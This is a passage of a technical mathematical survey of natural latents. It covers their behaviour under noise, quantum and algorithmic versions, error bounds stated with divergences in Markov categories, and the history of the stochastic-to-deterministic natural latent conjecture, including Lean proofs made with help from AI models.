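Measurement noise destroys the exact latent. If we add independent noise with standard deviation 0.1 to all four entries in the example, the larger canonical correlation falls from 1 to about 0.97. The observables still have about 2.1 bits of mutual information, but only constants are redundant. The theorem that a mediator determines every redundant latent still holds, but it now implies only that Bob's latent determines a constant. Averaging repeated measurements brings the correlation closer to 1 without reaching it. If each observable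 is the average of n readings of T, each with noise of variance 1, the correlation is n/(n + 1).

Stochastic natural latents are just as fragile. In Gauss, the posterior for a latent has the same spread whatever we observe, so the mean determines the whole posterior. The earlier conversion can therefore use the posterior mean instead of a distribution object, so a stochastic natural latent exists in Gauss only when a deterministic one does.

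Measured in bits, the failure stays large as the noise shrinks. Suppose X1 and X2 are single readings of T with equal, very small noise. Once we know X2, learning X1 still nearly halves the variance of our estimate of T, which gives us about half a bit of information. The same is true with X1 and X2 exchanged, so the two redundancy conditions fail by about 1 bit in total. The exact total is log₂(1 + ρ), where ρ is the correlation between X1 and X2. No other mediator gives a smaller total, which follows from Wyner's common information, a quantity that the canonical correlations determine for normal variables.

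### Why quantum systems can't be copied

Quantum theory describes a system by an algebra of measurable quantities, such as the two-by-two complex matrices for the spin of an electron. In ordinary probability, copying a value x corresponds to multiplying quantities, because it turns f(x)g(y), a quantity on two systems, into f(x)g(x). The product of two matrices can depend on their order, which breaks the rule that crossing the branches of a fork changes nothing.

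Matrix multiplication also fails to describe a physical process. Suppose we could copy a spin that points up along the y-axis, test whether one copy is up along z, and test whether the other is up along x. The matrix P for the z test and the matrix Q for the x test would give the event "both up" the probability

⟨ψ, PQψ⟩ = (1 + i)/4, where ψ = (1, i)/√2.

That isn't a probability at all. With the matrices in the other order, the result is (1 − i)/4.

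*Involutive Markov categories and the quantum de Finetti theorem* (Fritz and Lorenzin, 2023) keeps multiplication as a formal copying operation and changes the rules around it. An *involutive Markov category* has an additional operation on morphisms, the involution, which takes a linear map φ between algebras to the map that sends x to φ(x\*)\*, where the star is the conjugate transpose of a matrix. Swapping the two outputs of the copying map gives its involution, which explains why the two orders above give complex conjugates.

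The category contains maps that no experiment could carry out but that can be used in string diagram calculations. Fritz and Lorenzin call the collection of physically meaningful processes a *picture*. In their main example, these are the *completely positive unital* maps, which preserve total probability and never produce negative probabilities, even when the system is part of a larger one. The objects that behave classically and the picture's processes between them form an ordinary Markov category.

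Multiplication can be unbounded in infinite-dimensional systems, which causes a further difficulty. Physicists usually work with C\*-algebras, which contain the limits of all their convergent sequences. Fritz and Lorenzin drop this requirement and use pre-C\*-algebras, where unbounded maps can still be composed in parallel. Their categories are equivalent to the quantum Markov categories Arthur Parzygnat defined earlier, for which the only known example was finite-dimensional.

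### The quantum de Finetti theorem

Erling Størmer proved a quantum version of de Finetti's theorem. If the joint state of an infinite sequence of identical quantum systems stays the same under reordering, then we can produce that joint state by choosing a state Q for a single system at random and preparing every system independently in state Q. The joint state is therefore a mixture of states in which the systems are independent, which means that the systems are not *entangled*.

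Fritz and Lorenzin extend the theorem to a sequence that is correlated with another system. The extended theorem implies that the sequence is not entangled with that system, even though the assumptions don't rule out entanglement. They prove the extended theorem for both standard ways of combining infinite-dimensional algebras. They also express it as a universal property of the *state space*, the collection of one system's possible states, which plays a role similar to that of a distribution object.

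The latent Q is therefore a classical variable even when the observables are quantum. It mediates between the even and odd positions, as in ordinary probability, but it need not be redundant in this category. We worked out an example with coin flips whose bias has a uniform prior. The algebra for an infinite sequence of flips contains only quantities that we can approximate, with a uniform error bound, from finitely many flips. No finite number of flips rules out any range of biases, so no process in the category computes the bias from the even flips. The commutative part of the theory corresponds to continuous kernels between compact Hausdorff spaces, a Markov category that Fritz also discusses. The limiting frequency is a measurable but not continuous function of the sequence.

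### Can we state the mediator theorem for quantum systems?

The theorem that a mediating latent determines a redundant one also holds for quantum systems X1 and X2 if the latents are classical. Let Λ be a classical latent with finitely many values. It mediates if X1 and X2 are in independent quantum states given each value of Λ. A classical latent R is redundant if some measurement on X1 and some measurement on X2 both give R. The argument, worked out here, is that the two measurement results and Λ have an ordinary joint distribution. The results are independent given Λ and always equal, so Λ determines their shared value, R.

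Entanglement makes the theorem less useful. When two spins are in the entangled state (|00⟩ + |11⟩)/√2, measuring both along z always gives equal results, and so does measuring both along x. Each result is a redundant latent. But no single measurement of one spin gives both results, so there is no most informative redundant latent. There is no classical mediator either, since a mediator would make the joint state a mixture of independent states. In a Markov category, by contrast, Bob always has a mediator, because the pair (X1, X2) is one.

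The theorem has no settled statement for quantum latents. The definition of a mediator makes three copies of the latent, and the formal copying map can produce something that isn't a physical state. The definition of "function of" also needs a notion of almost sure equality. Fritz and Lorenzin give four, which are equivalent for classical systems but not in general. Stating a quantum version would require choosing among them and explaining what it means for Alice and Bob to hold the same latent when neither can copy it.

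### Natural latents for strings

Algorithmic information theory replaces probability distributions with individual strings. The *Kolmogorov complexity* K(x) of a string x is the length of the shortest program that prints it, and K(y|x) is the length of the shortest program that prints y when given x.

*A Solomonoff inductor walks into a bar* uses these lengths to define natural latents. A Solomonoff inductor is an idealised reasoner that considers every program that could have produced its data and favours the short ones. In the story, a customer and a bartender are both Solomonoff inductors. The customer points at an unfamiliar drink and orders "one of those", and the bartender serves what the customer expected, although neither has seen enough labelled examples to learn the other's categories.

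Let x1, …, xn be strings that each describe one drink. A machine rebuilds each xi from a shared string Λ and a string φi specific to that drink.

- **Mediation:** Λ and all the φi together are within ε bits of the shortest possible description of this form for the whole data set.
- **Redundancy:** for each i separately, Λ and some φ′i are within ε′ bits of the shortest possible description of xi.

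A string that contains the whole data set can satisfy mediation, with each φi giving the position of one drink. The empty string can satisfy redundancy. If Λ is a mediator and Λ′ is redundant, the theorem is

K(Λ′|Λ) ≤ O(ε + ε′ + log K(x)),

where x is the whole data set and O(…) means "at most a constant times". A short program therefore computes Λ′ from Λ. If both strings satisfy both conditions, short programs translate in each direction.

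A commenter on the post notes that it has no rigorous examples and suggests feeding random strings to a fixed program. Our running example is a simple case of this. Let b, u and w be independent random strings of a million bits each, with x1 = (b, u) and x2 = (b, w). With high probability, no description of the pair is much shorter than 3 million bits, and no description of x1 alone is much shorter than 2 million. Using b as the shared string achieves both lengths, so b is an algorithmic natural latent, up to small errors.

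When there are several kinds of drink, the inductors look for a way to sort the strings into groups so that each group has a non-empty natural latent and different groups share no information. If such a sorting exists, it is unique, because any two strings that share information must be in the same group. The post leaves open how errors affect this argument when it is unclear whether two strings share information. It also assumes that both inductors observe the same drinks, which it calls its "most egregious simplification". Another objection from the comments is that categories depend partly on what an agent cares about, and nothing in the definition represents preferences.

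### Why strings need their own theorem

The proof for strings closely follows the probabilistic one. It uses diagrams, with the error of a diagram defined as

Σ K(each string | its parents) − K(all the strings together).

There is a Dangly Bit Lemma and a rule for re-rooting chains, but the theorem is not an instance of the Markov-category version.

The algorithmic definition of mediation compares the lengths of descriptions, while the categorical one describes how to build a joint state. If we treat a particular string as a state, it is deterministic. Any two deterministic states are independent, so a trivial latent would mediate between any two strings. In the algorithmic theory, however, the empty string mediates only between strings that share almost no information.

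The identities are also approximate. The chain rule K(x, y) = K(x) + K(y|x) and re-rooting hold only up to a logarithmic error. Equations in a category can be combined any number of times, but here the errors accumulate. For example, if one 100-bit program computes y from x and another computes z from y, combining them gives a program of about 200 bits that computes z from x. We could consider families of ever longer strings and ignore logarithmic differences, but single strings would still behave like constants.

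### Condensation for programs

*A way to think about Condensation in the algorithmic setting* presents a simple algorithmic version of condensation that its author considers somewhat flawed. A top program prints all the observations and can look up other strings in a list. To score a set of observations, we delete as many strings as possible while the program still prints those observations correctly, then add up the lengths of what remains.

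In an image of two red squares on black, the list might have one string for the idea of a red square and one for each square. To print the pixels of one square, the program needs the top string and two of these strings, which together are close to the shortest possible description of those pixels. The program needs the same three strings to print a single pixel from that square, so the pixel's score is poor.

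The flaw appears in a long random string in which 70% of the bits are 1. The top program should record the 70%, and each bit should have its own string. But a non-empty string has at least 1 bit, while an optimal code uses only about 0.88 bits per bit of data. For 1,000 bits of data, the separate strings take 1,000 bits instead of about 881. The program can leave out the 70%, or it can store the bits in groups and score badly on single bits.

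The post suggests fixing this by having the top program assign probabilities to the other strings, an idea it attributes to possibly unfinished work by Eisenstat. This reintroduces probabilities, which the theory had replaced with lengths. A string with probability p then takes log₂(1/p) bits, so a 1 takes about 0.51 bits and a 0 about 1.74, which gives the right average.

### Diagrams for anything with a chain rule

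A different generalisation covers entropy and Kolmogorov complexity together. Information theorists often draw entropies as overlapping discs, where the overlap of two discs is their mutual information. *Information Decomposition Diagrams Applied beyond Shannon Entropy* (2022) shows that such diagrams need very little structure. We must be able to combine variables so that order and repetition make no difference, and to condition on them. We also need a function F that satisfies the chain rule

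F(X, Y) = F(X) + F(Y|X).

The overlap of X and Y is then F(X; Y) = F(X) − F(X|Y), and overlaps of more variables are defined similarly. Besides entropy, examples of F include several versions of Kolmogorov complexity, cross-entropy and generalisation error from machine learning.

Lang, de Mulatier and colleagues (2026), in *Abstract Markov Random Fields*, define independence in this setting as an overlap of two variables being 0. They characterise graphical models by which regions of the diagram are 0. They note that the meaning of the larger overlaps is still unclear for Kolmogorov complexity.

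We can use these diagrams to see how much of the mediator theorem depends on the chain rule alone. For any such F, expanding the regions gives an identity, worked out here:

F(R|Λ) = F(X1; X2|Λ) − F(X1; X2|Λ, R) + F(R; X1|Λ, X2) + F(R|Λ, X1).

For entropy, the first term on the right is 0 if Λ mediates, and the last two are 0 if R is redundant. The subtracted term can't be negative, so H(R|Λ) = 0 and Λ determines R. Kolmogorov complexity satisfies the same inequalities up to logarithmic errors, which gives another way to prove the theorem for strings.

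But the chain rule doesn't guarantee the inequalities. Take F to be the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, the average number of extra bits we need to encode samples from a distribution P with a code designed for another distribution Q. Let X1 = (R, A1) and X2 = (R, A2), with these two distributions:

| | R | A1 and A2 |
|---|---|---|
| P | always 1 | two copies of one fair bit |
| Q | a fair bit | independent fair bits |

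The divergence is 1 bit for X1, 1 bit for X2 and 2 bits for the pair, so their overlap is 0 and a constant passes the test for a mediator. Each observable determines R, so F(R|X1) = F(R|X2) = 0. But given the constant, F(R) is still 1 bit, so the conclusion fails. The constant doesn't mediate under P or Q, and the overlap is 0 only because two contributions cancel. Lang and colleagues show that the right regions do vanish when all the distributions involved satisfy the same graph.

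## Approximate latents and measures of error

Exact natural latents are rare, so Wentworth and Lorell prove their theorems with error bounds. A plain Markov category cannot express such bounds because it has no measure of how far apart two unequal states are.

### Entropy as distance from determinism

Perrone (2022) adds a measure of distance to the axioms. A *divergence* on a Markov category assigns a number D(f ‖ f′), from 0 to infinity, to any two morphisms f and f′ from X to Y, with D(f ‖ f) = 0. It doesn't have to be symmetric. It must satisfy two rules:

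D(g ∘ f ‖ g′ ∘ f′) ≤ D(g ‖ g′) + D(f ‖ f′),
D(f ⊗ g ‖ f′ ⊗ g′) ≤ D(f ‖ f′) + D(g ‖ g′).

If g = g′, the first rule becomes the *data-processing inequality*: processing two states in the same way cannot move them further apart.

The standard example is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which for two distributions is D(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(x) log₂(P(x)/Q(x)). For two processes, it is the largest divergence between their output distributions over all inputs. Another example is *total variation*, the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q assign to the same event. Total variation is a *metric*, meaning that it is symmetric and satisfies the triangle inequality, while KL divergence has neither property.

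A process is deterministic if copying its output equals running it twice on copies of its input. Perrone defines the entropy of a process f as the divergence between these two procedures:

H_D(f) = D(copy ∘ f ‖ (f ⊗ f) ∘ copy).

For the noisy wire that flips a bit with probability 1/4, the KL divergence between the two resulting distributions is 0.81 bits, which equals the Shannon entropy of the output. Their total variation distance is 0.375, the probability that two independent outputs differ. Ecologists call this quantity the Gini–Simpson index and use it to measure species diversity.

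### The worst input and the average input

Wentworth and Lorell start from the diagram Y ← X → Y, which holds exactly when Y is a function of X. They calculate its error as the KL divergence between the true distribution, with Y copied, and a distribution that samples Y twice from P(Y|X):

Σ P(x, y) log₂ [P(x, y) / (P(x) P(y|x)²)] = −Σ P(x, y) log₂ P(y|x) = H(Y|X).

H(Y|X) compares the same two procedures as Perrone's entropy, but the values can differ because H(Y|X) averages over the inputs, while Perrone's entropy takes the maximum. The running example included a process that reads both observables and outputs B, but flips a coin if the two copies of B disagree. The copies never disagree, so H(Y|X) is 0, but Perrone's entropy is 1 bit because it still includes that input.

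The two calculations agree exactly if we apply the divergence to joint states that keep a copy of X. Perrone also defines a conditional entropy, which equals Shannon's H(Y|X) under KL divergence. This is the right version for latents because it is the approximate counterpart of almost sure determinism. In *A Markov Categorical Framework for Language Modeling*, Zhang (2025) draws the same distinction when measuring how random a language model's choice of the next word is, separating the entropy of the final step from the average over the contexts that actually occur.

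Conditional entropy does not simply add up when processes run in sequence, but it satisfies a weaker rule that Fullwood and Parzygnat (2021) identify in *The information loss of a stochastic map*. They call this rule semi-functoriality and define it for any Markov category. They then characterise conditional entropy using an information-theoretic version of Bayes' rule.

### Adding up the errors

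The error of a graph is the KL divergence from the true distribution to the one obtained by multiplying each variable's distribution given its parents. For a mediator this error is I(X1; X2 | Λ). The calculations depend on the *chain rule* for KL divergence:

D(P(X, Y) ‖ Q(X, Y)) = D(P(X) ‖ Q(X)) + E_P[D(P(Y|X) ‖ Q(Y|X))].

By the chain rule, a graph's error splits into one non-negative term for each variable. Wentworth and Lorell use this to give error bounds for their graph rules:

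| Rule | Error of the result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Frankenstein | at most the sum of the original graphs' errors | each variable's term already occurs in one of the sums |
| Factorisation transfer from Q to P | at most D(P ‖ Q) | P's own conditionals fit P at least as well as Q's |
| Bookkeeping | no more than the original graph's error | apply factorisation transfer to the first graph's distribution |
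| Dangly Bit | ε + ε′ | attaching Y to X adds I(Y; Z \| X), which is at most H(Y\|X) |

The approximate mediator theorem combines these bounds. If Λ mediates to within ε_med and each observable determines R to within ε_red, then

H(R|Λ) ≤ ε_med + 2ε_red.

The following proof was worked out here to match the steps of the exact one. Let P be the true distribution of Λ, X1, X2, R and a copy R′ of R. Compare it with

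Q = P(λ) P(x1|λ) P(x2|λ) P(r|x1) P(r′|x2).

1. By the chain rule, D(P ‖ Q) is at most I(X1; X2 | Λ) + H(R|X1) + H(R|X2).
2. Discard X1 and X2 from both distributions. By data processing, the divergence does not grow.
3. Q now produces R and R′ from Λ by two separate processes. Replacing each with P's own conditional of R given Λ cannot increase the divergence. What is left is the error of R ← Λ → R, which equals H(R|Λ).

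### Two medians

Wentworth and Lorell illustrate the bound with Carol, who flips a coin 1,000 times, records the median, and then does the same with another 1,000 flips. The median is 1 if at least half the flips are heads and 0 otherwise. Carol's prior for the coin's bias is uniform.

Let R be the median of the first batch. The bias mediates exactly, so ε_med = 0. The second batch leaves 0.058 bits of uncertainty about R, nearly all of it from coins whose bias is within about 0.03 of one half. The theorem therefore implies that the bias determines the median to within about 0.12 bits.

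We can halve this bound because the first batch determines its own median exactly, so only one of the two redundancy errors is non-zero. Wentworth and Lorell leave this improvement as an exercise. The actual value of H(R|Λ), calculated for this report with a normal approximation, is about 0.041 bits.

The median is close to redundant, but it is a poor mediator. The two batches have about 3.9 bits of mutual information, and about 2.9 bits remain once we know the median. If an agent's latent explains the correlation between the batches, Carol can expect it to determine her median, but she can't use the median in its place.

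### Other measures of error

Steps 1 and 3 of the proof use the chain rule, and step 2 needs only data processing. Step 3 can fail for total variation. Suppose two bits are both 0 with probability 0.9 and both 1 with probability 0.1. The product of their marginals is at distance 0.18 from the true distribution. The bits are also independent under the distribution that always gives (0, 0), which is at distance only 0.1. So under total variation, a distribution's own conditionals may not give the best fit.

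The theorem still holds for any divergence that is a metric, but with a larger constant. Suppose the category has conditionals. Let μ be the mediation error, and let δ1 and δ2 be the errors of the two-copy diagrams for R over X1 and X2, all measured on joint states. Then R ← Λ → R has error at most 3(μ + δ1 + δ2). The proof, worked out for this report, uses string diagrams, the data processing inequality and the triangle inequality.

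1. **The hidden step, with an error.** Suppose Y is a function of X to within δ, where f is the conditional of Y given X. Let c be a conditional of any other variables Z given X and Y. The two-copy diagram compares a state with two equal copies of Y to a state with two separate runs of f. In both, use the second Y as the input to c. The first state becomes ω(x, y, z) and the second becomes f(y|x) ω(x, z). By data processing, these are at most δ apart.
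2. **Recompute both copies of R.** Recompute one copy from X1 and the other from X2, replace the joint state of Λ, X1 and X2 with its factorised version, and discard the observables. By the triangle inequality, the total change is at most ε = μ + δ1 + δ2.
3. **Use the true conditional.** The two copies now come from Λ through two processes. Discarding either copy shows that the other process is within ε of the true conditional of R given Λ. Replacing both processes therefore adds at most 2ε.

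If we set every distance between unequal morphisms to infinity, this becomes the exact theorem. The other proof of the hidden step, which uses causality, does not carry over in the same way, because the causality axiom relates only exact equalities. The approximate theorem in Stoch therefore needs either a separate argument or an extra assumption about how distances behave when we add variables.

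### When the predictions agree only approximately

The theorem about Alice and Bob allows errors in the latent conditions but assumes that the agents make exactly the same predictions. This assumption is hard to relax under KL divergence. Wentworth and Lorell discuss this weakness in a post on small mixtures. The following example is of the same kind, but the calculation was done for this report.

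Let X1 and X2 each be a string of one million bits. Alice almost always expects two copies of one random string, but gives probability 2⁻⁵⁰ to independent strings. Bob almost always expects independent strings, but gives probability 2⁻⁵⁰ to copies. For Alice, X1 is a natural latent with a total error below a billionth of a bit. For Bob, a constant is a natural latent with the same error bound. Alice's latent therefore contains a million bits that Bob's lacks, even though the KL divergence between their predictions is only about 50 bits in either direction. With longer strings, the gap between the latents can exceed any fixed multiple of the errors and divergences combined.

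Fifty bits is small only compared with a million. The total variation distance between Alice's and Bob's predictions is almost 1, which means that they disagree about what they will almost certainly see, and one observation would usually show which of them is right.

In a second example, the predictions really are close. Alice is certain that the strings are copies, and Bob thinks so with probability 0.999. The divergence from Alice's predictions to Bob's is 0.0014 bits. If Bob uses X2 as his latent and Alice reads hers from X1, the two latents are equal with probability 0.999 in Bob's model. The conditional entropy of Alice's latent given Bob's is still about 1,000 bits, because in the remaining cases Bob's latent carries no information about the million-bit string X1.

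Total variation handles both examples better. If the agents' predictions are within distance τ, moving Alice's latent into Bob's model by computing it from X1 increases its redundancy errors by at most a constant multiple of τ, and the metric version of the theorem still applies. This argument, also worked out here, gives a guarantee that tolerates small disagreements. The guarantee is weaker in one respect, because a small total variation error still allows the translation to be completely wrong on rare occasions.

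### Many latents at once

Eisenstat's objectivity theorem, Theorem 6.8 in his work on condensation, is the approximate result for models with many latents. We can derive a bound of this kind from a slightly more general form of the mediator inequality. If A and B each determine C, then for any R,

H(R|C) ≤ H(R|A) + H(R|B) + I(A; B | C).

To apply it, take one of Alice's latents R and several sets of observables A1, …, Ak, each of which gives a good estimate of R. Bob's latents above any member of A1 determine the observables in A1, so they also give a good estimate of R. The same holds for each of the other sets. Now intersect these groups of Bob's latents one at a time. Each intersection adds an estimation error for the new set and an error for how well the shared latents mediate. At the end,

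H(R | Bob's latents above some member of every Ai) ≤ (sum of k estimation errors) + (sum of k − 1 mediation errors).

To show that R doesn't depend on a particular latent of Bob's, we therefore look for a set of observables that reveals R but is unaffected by that latent. The exact theorem for perfect condensations needed only one observable, but here we may need a large set, such as many of the sums that involve one biased die.

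The errors add up with every latent we exclude, so Eisenstat defines an *almost perfect condensation* by three conditions: there are not too many latents, a large enough share of the relevant observables approximately reveals each latent, and the containment graph approximately holds. If Bob has 20 latents and every error is at most 0.01 bits, we need at most 20 sets, and the bound is below 0.4 bits. If the latents of both agents also affect sufficiently different sets of observables, Eisenstat expects their latents to match one to one. Without that separation, a small group of Bob's latents still determines each of Alice's.

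### Rounding a continuous latent

After 1,000 flips of a coin, or any finite number, the posterior over its bias is still continuous, so specifying the bias exactly would take infinitely many bits. H(Λ|X1) is therefore infinite, and the bias fails the deterministic redundancy condition by an infinite amount. In Perrone's terms, copying a continuous variable gives two equal values, while two independent samples are equal with probability 0, so the KL divergence between these cases is infinite. The total variation distance is 1, its maximum value.

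A rounded bias has finite entropy, but rounding discards information that a mediator needs. The following approximate calculation, done here, rounds the bias to equal intervals for two batches of 1,000 flips:

| Intervals | Mediation error (bits) | Each redundancy error (bits) | Total (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.88 | 0 | 3.88 |
| 2 | 2.93 | 0.04 | 3.01 |
| 4 | 2.02 | 0.11 | 2.25 |
| 8 | 1.20 | 0.25 | 1.69 |
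| 16 | 0.54 | 0.51 | 1.56 |
| no rounding | 0 | infinite | infinite |

With 32 intervals, the total rises again to about 2.1 bits. Longer batches allow finer rounding but hardly reduce the best total. If we make each batch four times as long and double the number of intervals, the latent carries one more bit and the errors stay about the same. The rounded bias therefore becomes a better approximate natural latent only in the sense that its errors are smaller relative to the information it contains.

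The unrounded bias, treated as a stochastic natural latent, has a smaller total error than any rounding in the table. Its mediation error is 0, and its redundancy errors add up to about 1 bit, as they did for two noisy readings of a normal variable. The best rounding has a total error of 1.56 bits.

Statisticians meet the same problem when they compress data before estimating a parameter. In *Intrinsic Information Rates of Summaries in Simulation-Based Inference*, Bansal, Poudel and Scott (2026) prove that if posteriors vary continuously with the data, a summary must carry infinite information to preserve them exactly. In regular models with d parameters and n observations, keeping the loss bounded takes at least (d/2) log n nats, up to a constant, where a nat is about 1.44 bits. This is true even if a sufficient statistic of fixed dimension exists, because the statistic must be recorded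 more precisely as n grows.

Bansal and colleagues also compare deterministic summaries, such as rounding, with noisy ones. If no observation can rule out any parameter value, and the limit on information is too low to preserve the posterior exactly, some noisy summary loses strictly less information than every deterministic one. For normal data, the best summary is the sample mean plus noise. Requiring latents to be deterministic can therefore lose extra bits of information. If the limit is on the number of possible values instead, a deterministic summary is best.

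### From stochastic to deterministic, with errors

Wentworth and Lorell conjectured that this cost is at most a constant factor. For two observables, the conjecture compares two totals:

- **stochastic:** I(X1; X2 | Λ) + I(Λ; X1 | X2) + I(Λ; X2 | X1)
- **deterministic:** I(X1; X2 | Γ) + H(Γ|X1) + H(Γ|X2), where Γ is a function of (X1, X2).

The claim is that there is a constant C such that, for every finite distribution, some Γ has a deterministic total at most C times the stochastic total of every Λ.

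In August 2025 they posted a proof with a factor of 9. They first replaced Λ with a fresh sample Λ′ from its distribution given X2. This makes one redundancy condition exact, and they claimed that the other errors grow by at most a factor of 9. They then considered latents where none of the three errors can be reduced without increasing another. If one redundancy condition holds exactly, merging values of such a latent makes it deterministic without increasing any of the errors.

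The resampling step was wrong. *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)* argues for it by revealing Λ only with a small probability z and otherwise outputting a constant. This multiplies every error by z, so a bound that holds for tiny errors would hold for all errors. For tiny errors, the paper replaces KL divergence with the squared Hellinger distance, which is a squared Euclidean distance, and uses Euclidean geometry to derive the bound.

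Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood found that this replacement is invalid. It requires the ratio of the two distributions to be close to 1 at every value, and scaling by z doesn't change the ratios. For example, if an outcome has probability z under one distribution and z/100 under the other, the KL divergence remains about 2.2 times its supposed approximation as z goes to 0. They also found counterexamples to the resampling claim itself, and later counterexamples showed that no constant factor works. Both pairs of researchers had previously seen numerical counterexamples and suspected rounding errors.

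The conjecture remained open, because resampling was only one way to prove it. In *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent*, Alfred Harwood and Jeremy Gillen searched numerically for bad cases and found no ratio above about 1.82. They also came close to a proof for two binary observables that are each 0 or 1 with equal probability.

They also noted that two simple deterministic latents are always available. A constant has total error I(X1; X2), and a copy of one observable has total error H(X1|X2) or H(X2|X1). For the noisy bit, the constant's total error is 0.32 bits, less than the 0.42 bits of the original latent L. But these latents aren't enough to prove the conjecture in general. In the running example, all three of these errors are 1 bit, even though B is an exact natural latent.

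In August 2026 Lorell proved the conjecture with a constant of 1771, after about a month of work with large language models. The proof is written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and it also settles a formal statement of the conjecture that another researcher had written independently. With further help from AI models, contributors reduced the constant to 698 and then to 96. A separate Lean proof shows that the constant cannot be below 1.948, so the smallest value found in the earlier searches was too low.

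A constant of 96 is still too large for many examples. For the two batches of 1,000 flips, the stochastic total is about 1 bit, so the theorem guarantees a deterministic latent with a total of at most about 96 bits, but a constant latent already achieves 3.9 bits. The theorem is informative only when the stochastic errors are very small compared with those of the simple latents. Lorell hopes to reach a single-digit constant, and a proof that gives a constant close to the true value would probably also explain more about why the theorem holds.

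Another Lean proof covers any number of observables, with a constant that depends on that number. It applies when each observable alone approximately determines the latent, when all but one are needed, and in the cases between.

The conjecture is false in a stronger version, in which the deterministic latent must have no more mediation error than the stochastic one and only its redundancy errors may grow by a constant factor. The AI model Claude Opus 5 found a counterexample, which we can apply to the noisy bit. Let Λ reveal X1 with probability 0.01 and otherwise output a blank. Its mediation error is 1% below that of a constant, and its redundancy errors add up to 0.0068 bits. A constant is ruled out because it has more mediation error than Λ, and every other deterministic latent has redundancy errors of at least 0.68 bits. A stochastic latent can reveal a deterministic one a small fraction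 of the time, which no deterministic latent can do, so we can make the ratio between these redundancy errors as large as we like by having Λ reveal X1 less often.

### Which parts have a diagrammatic proof

One result from the attempt to repair the resampling step does translate into string diagrams. Let P be the joint distribution of X1, X2 and Λ. Define three others with the same observables:

- Q samples Λ from its distribution given X1.
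- S samples Λ from its distribution given X2.
- R starts from Q and resamples Λ from Q's distribution of Λ given X2.

The theorem is D(P ‖ R) ≤ D(P ‖ Q) + D(P ‖ S). So if each observable alone nearly accounts for Λ, imposing the two conditions in turn changes the distribution very little.

The published proof has two steps. The first is D(S ‖ R) ≤ D(P ‖ Q), which follows from the data processing inequality, because discarding X1 and redrawing it from X2 turns P into S and Q into R. The second is the identity D(P ‖ R) = D(P ‖ S) + D(S ‖ R), which is specific to KL divergence. For a metric we can use the triangle inequality instead, so the theorem holds for every metric divergence on a Markov category with conditionals.

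The stochastic-to-deterministic theorem has no known diagrammatic proof. The proof with constant 698 relies on inequalities about real numbers, including a bound based on the highest correlation between functions of the two observables. A counterexample worked out for this report shows that conditionals and a divergence are not enough. In the earlier category with weights 0, ε and 1, let the divergence be 0 for equal morphisms and infinite for unequal ones. This divergence satisfies Perrone's rules, and the category has conditionals. The category also contains a stochastic natural latent with total error 0 but no deterministic one, so the theorem fails there for every constant. A diagrammatic proof would need a further axiom that excludes this category, such as a quantitative version of the rule that almost surely equal processes have almost surely equal posteriors.
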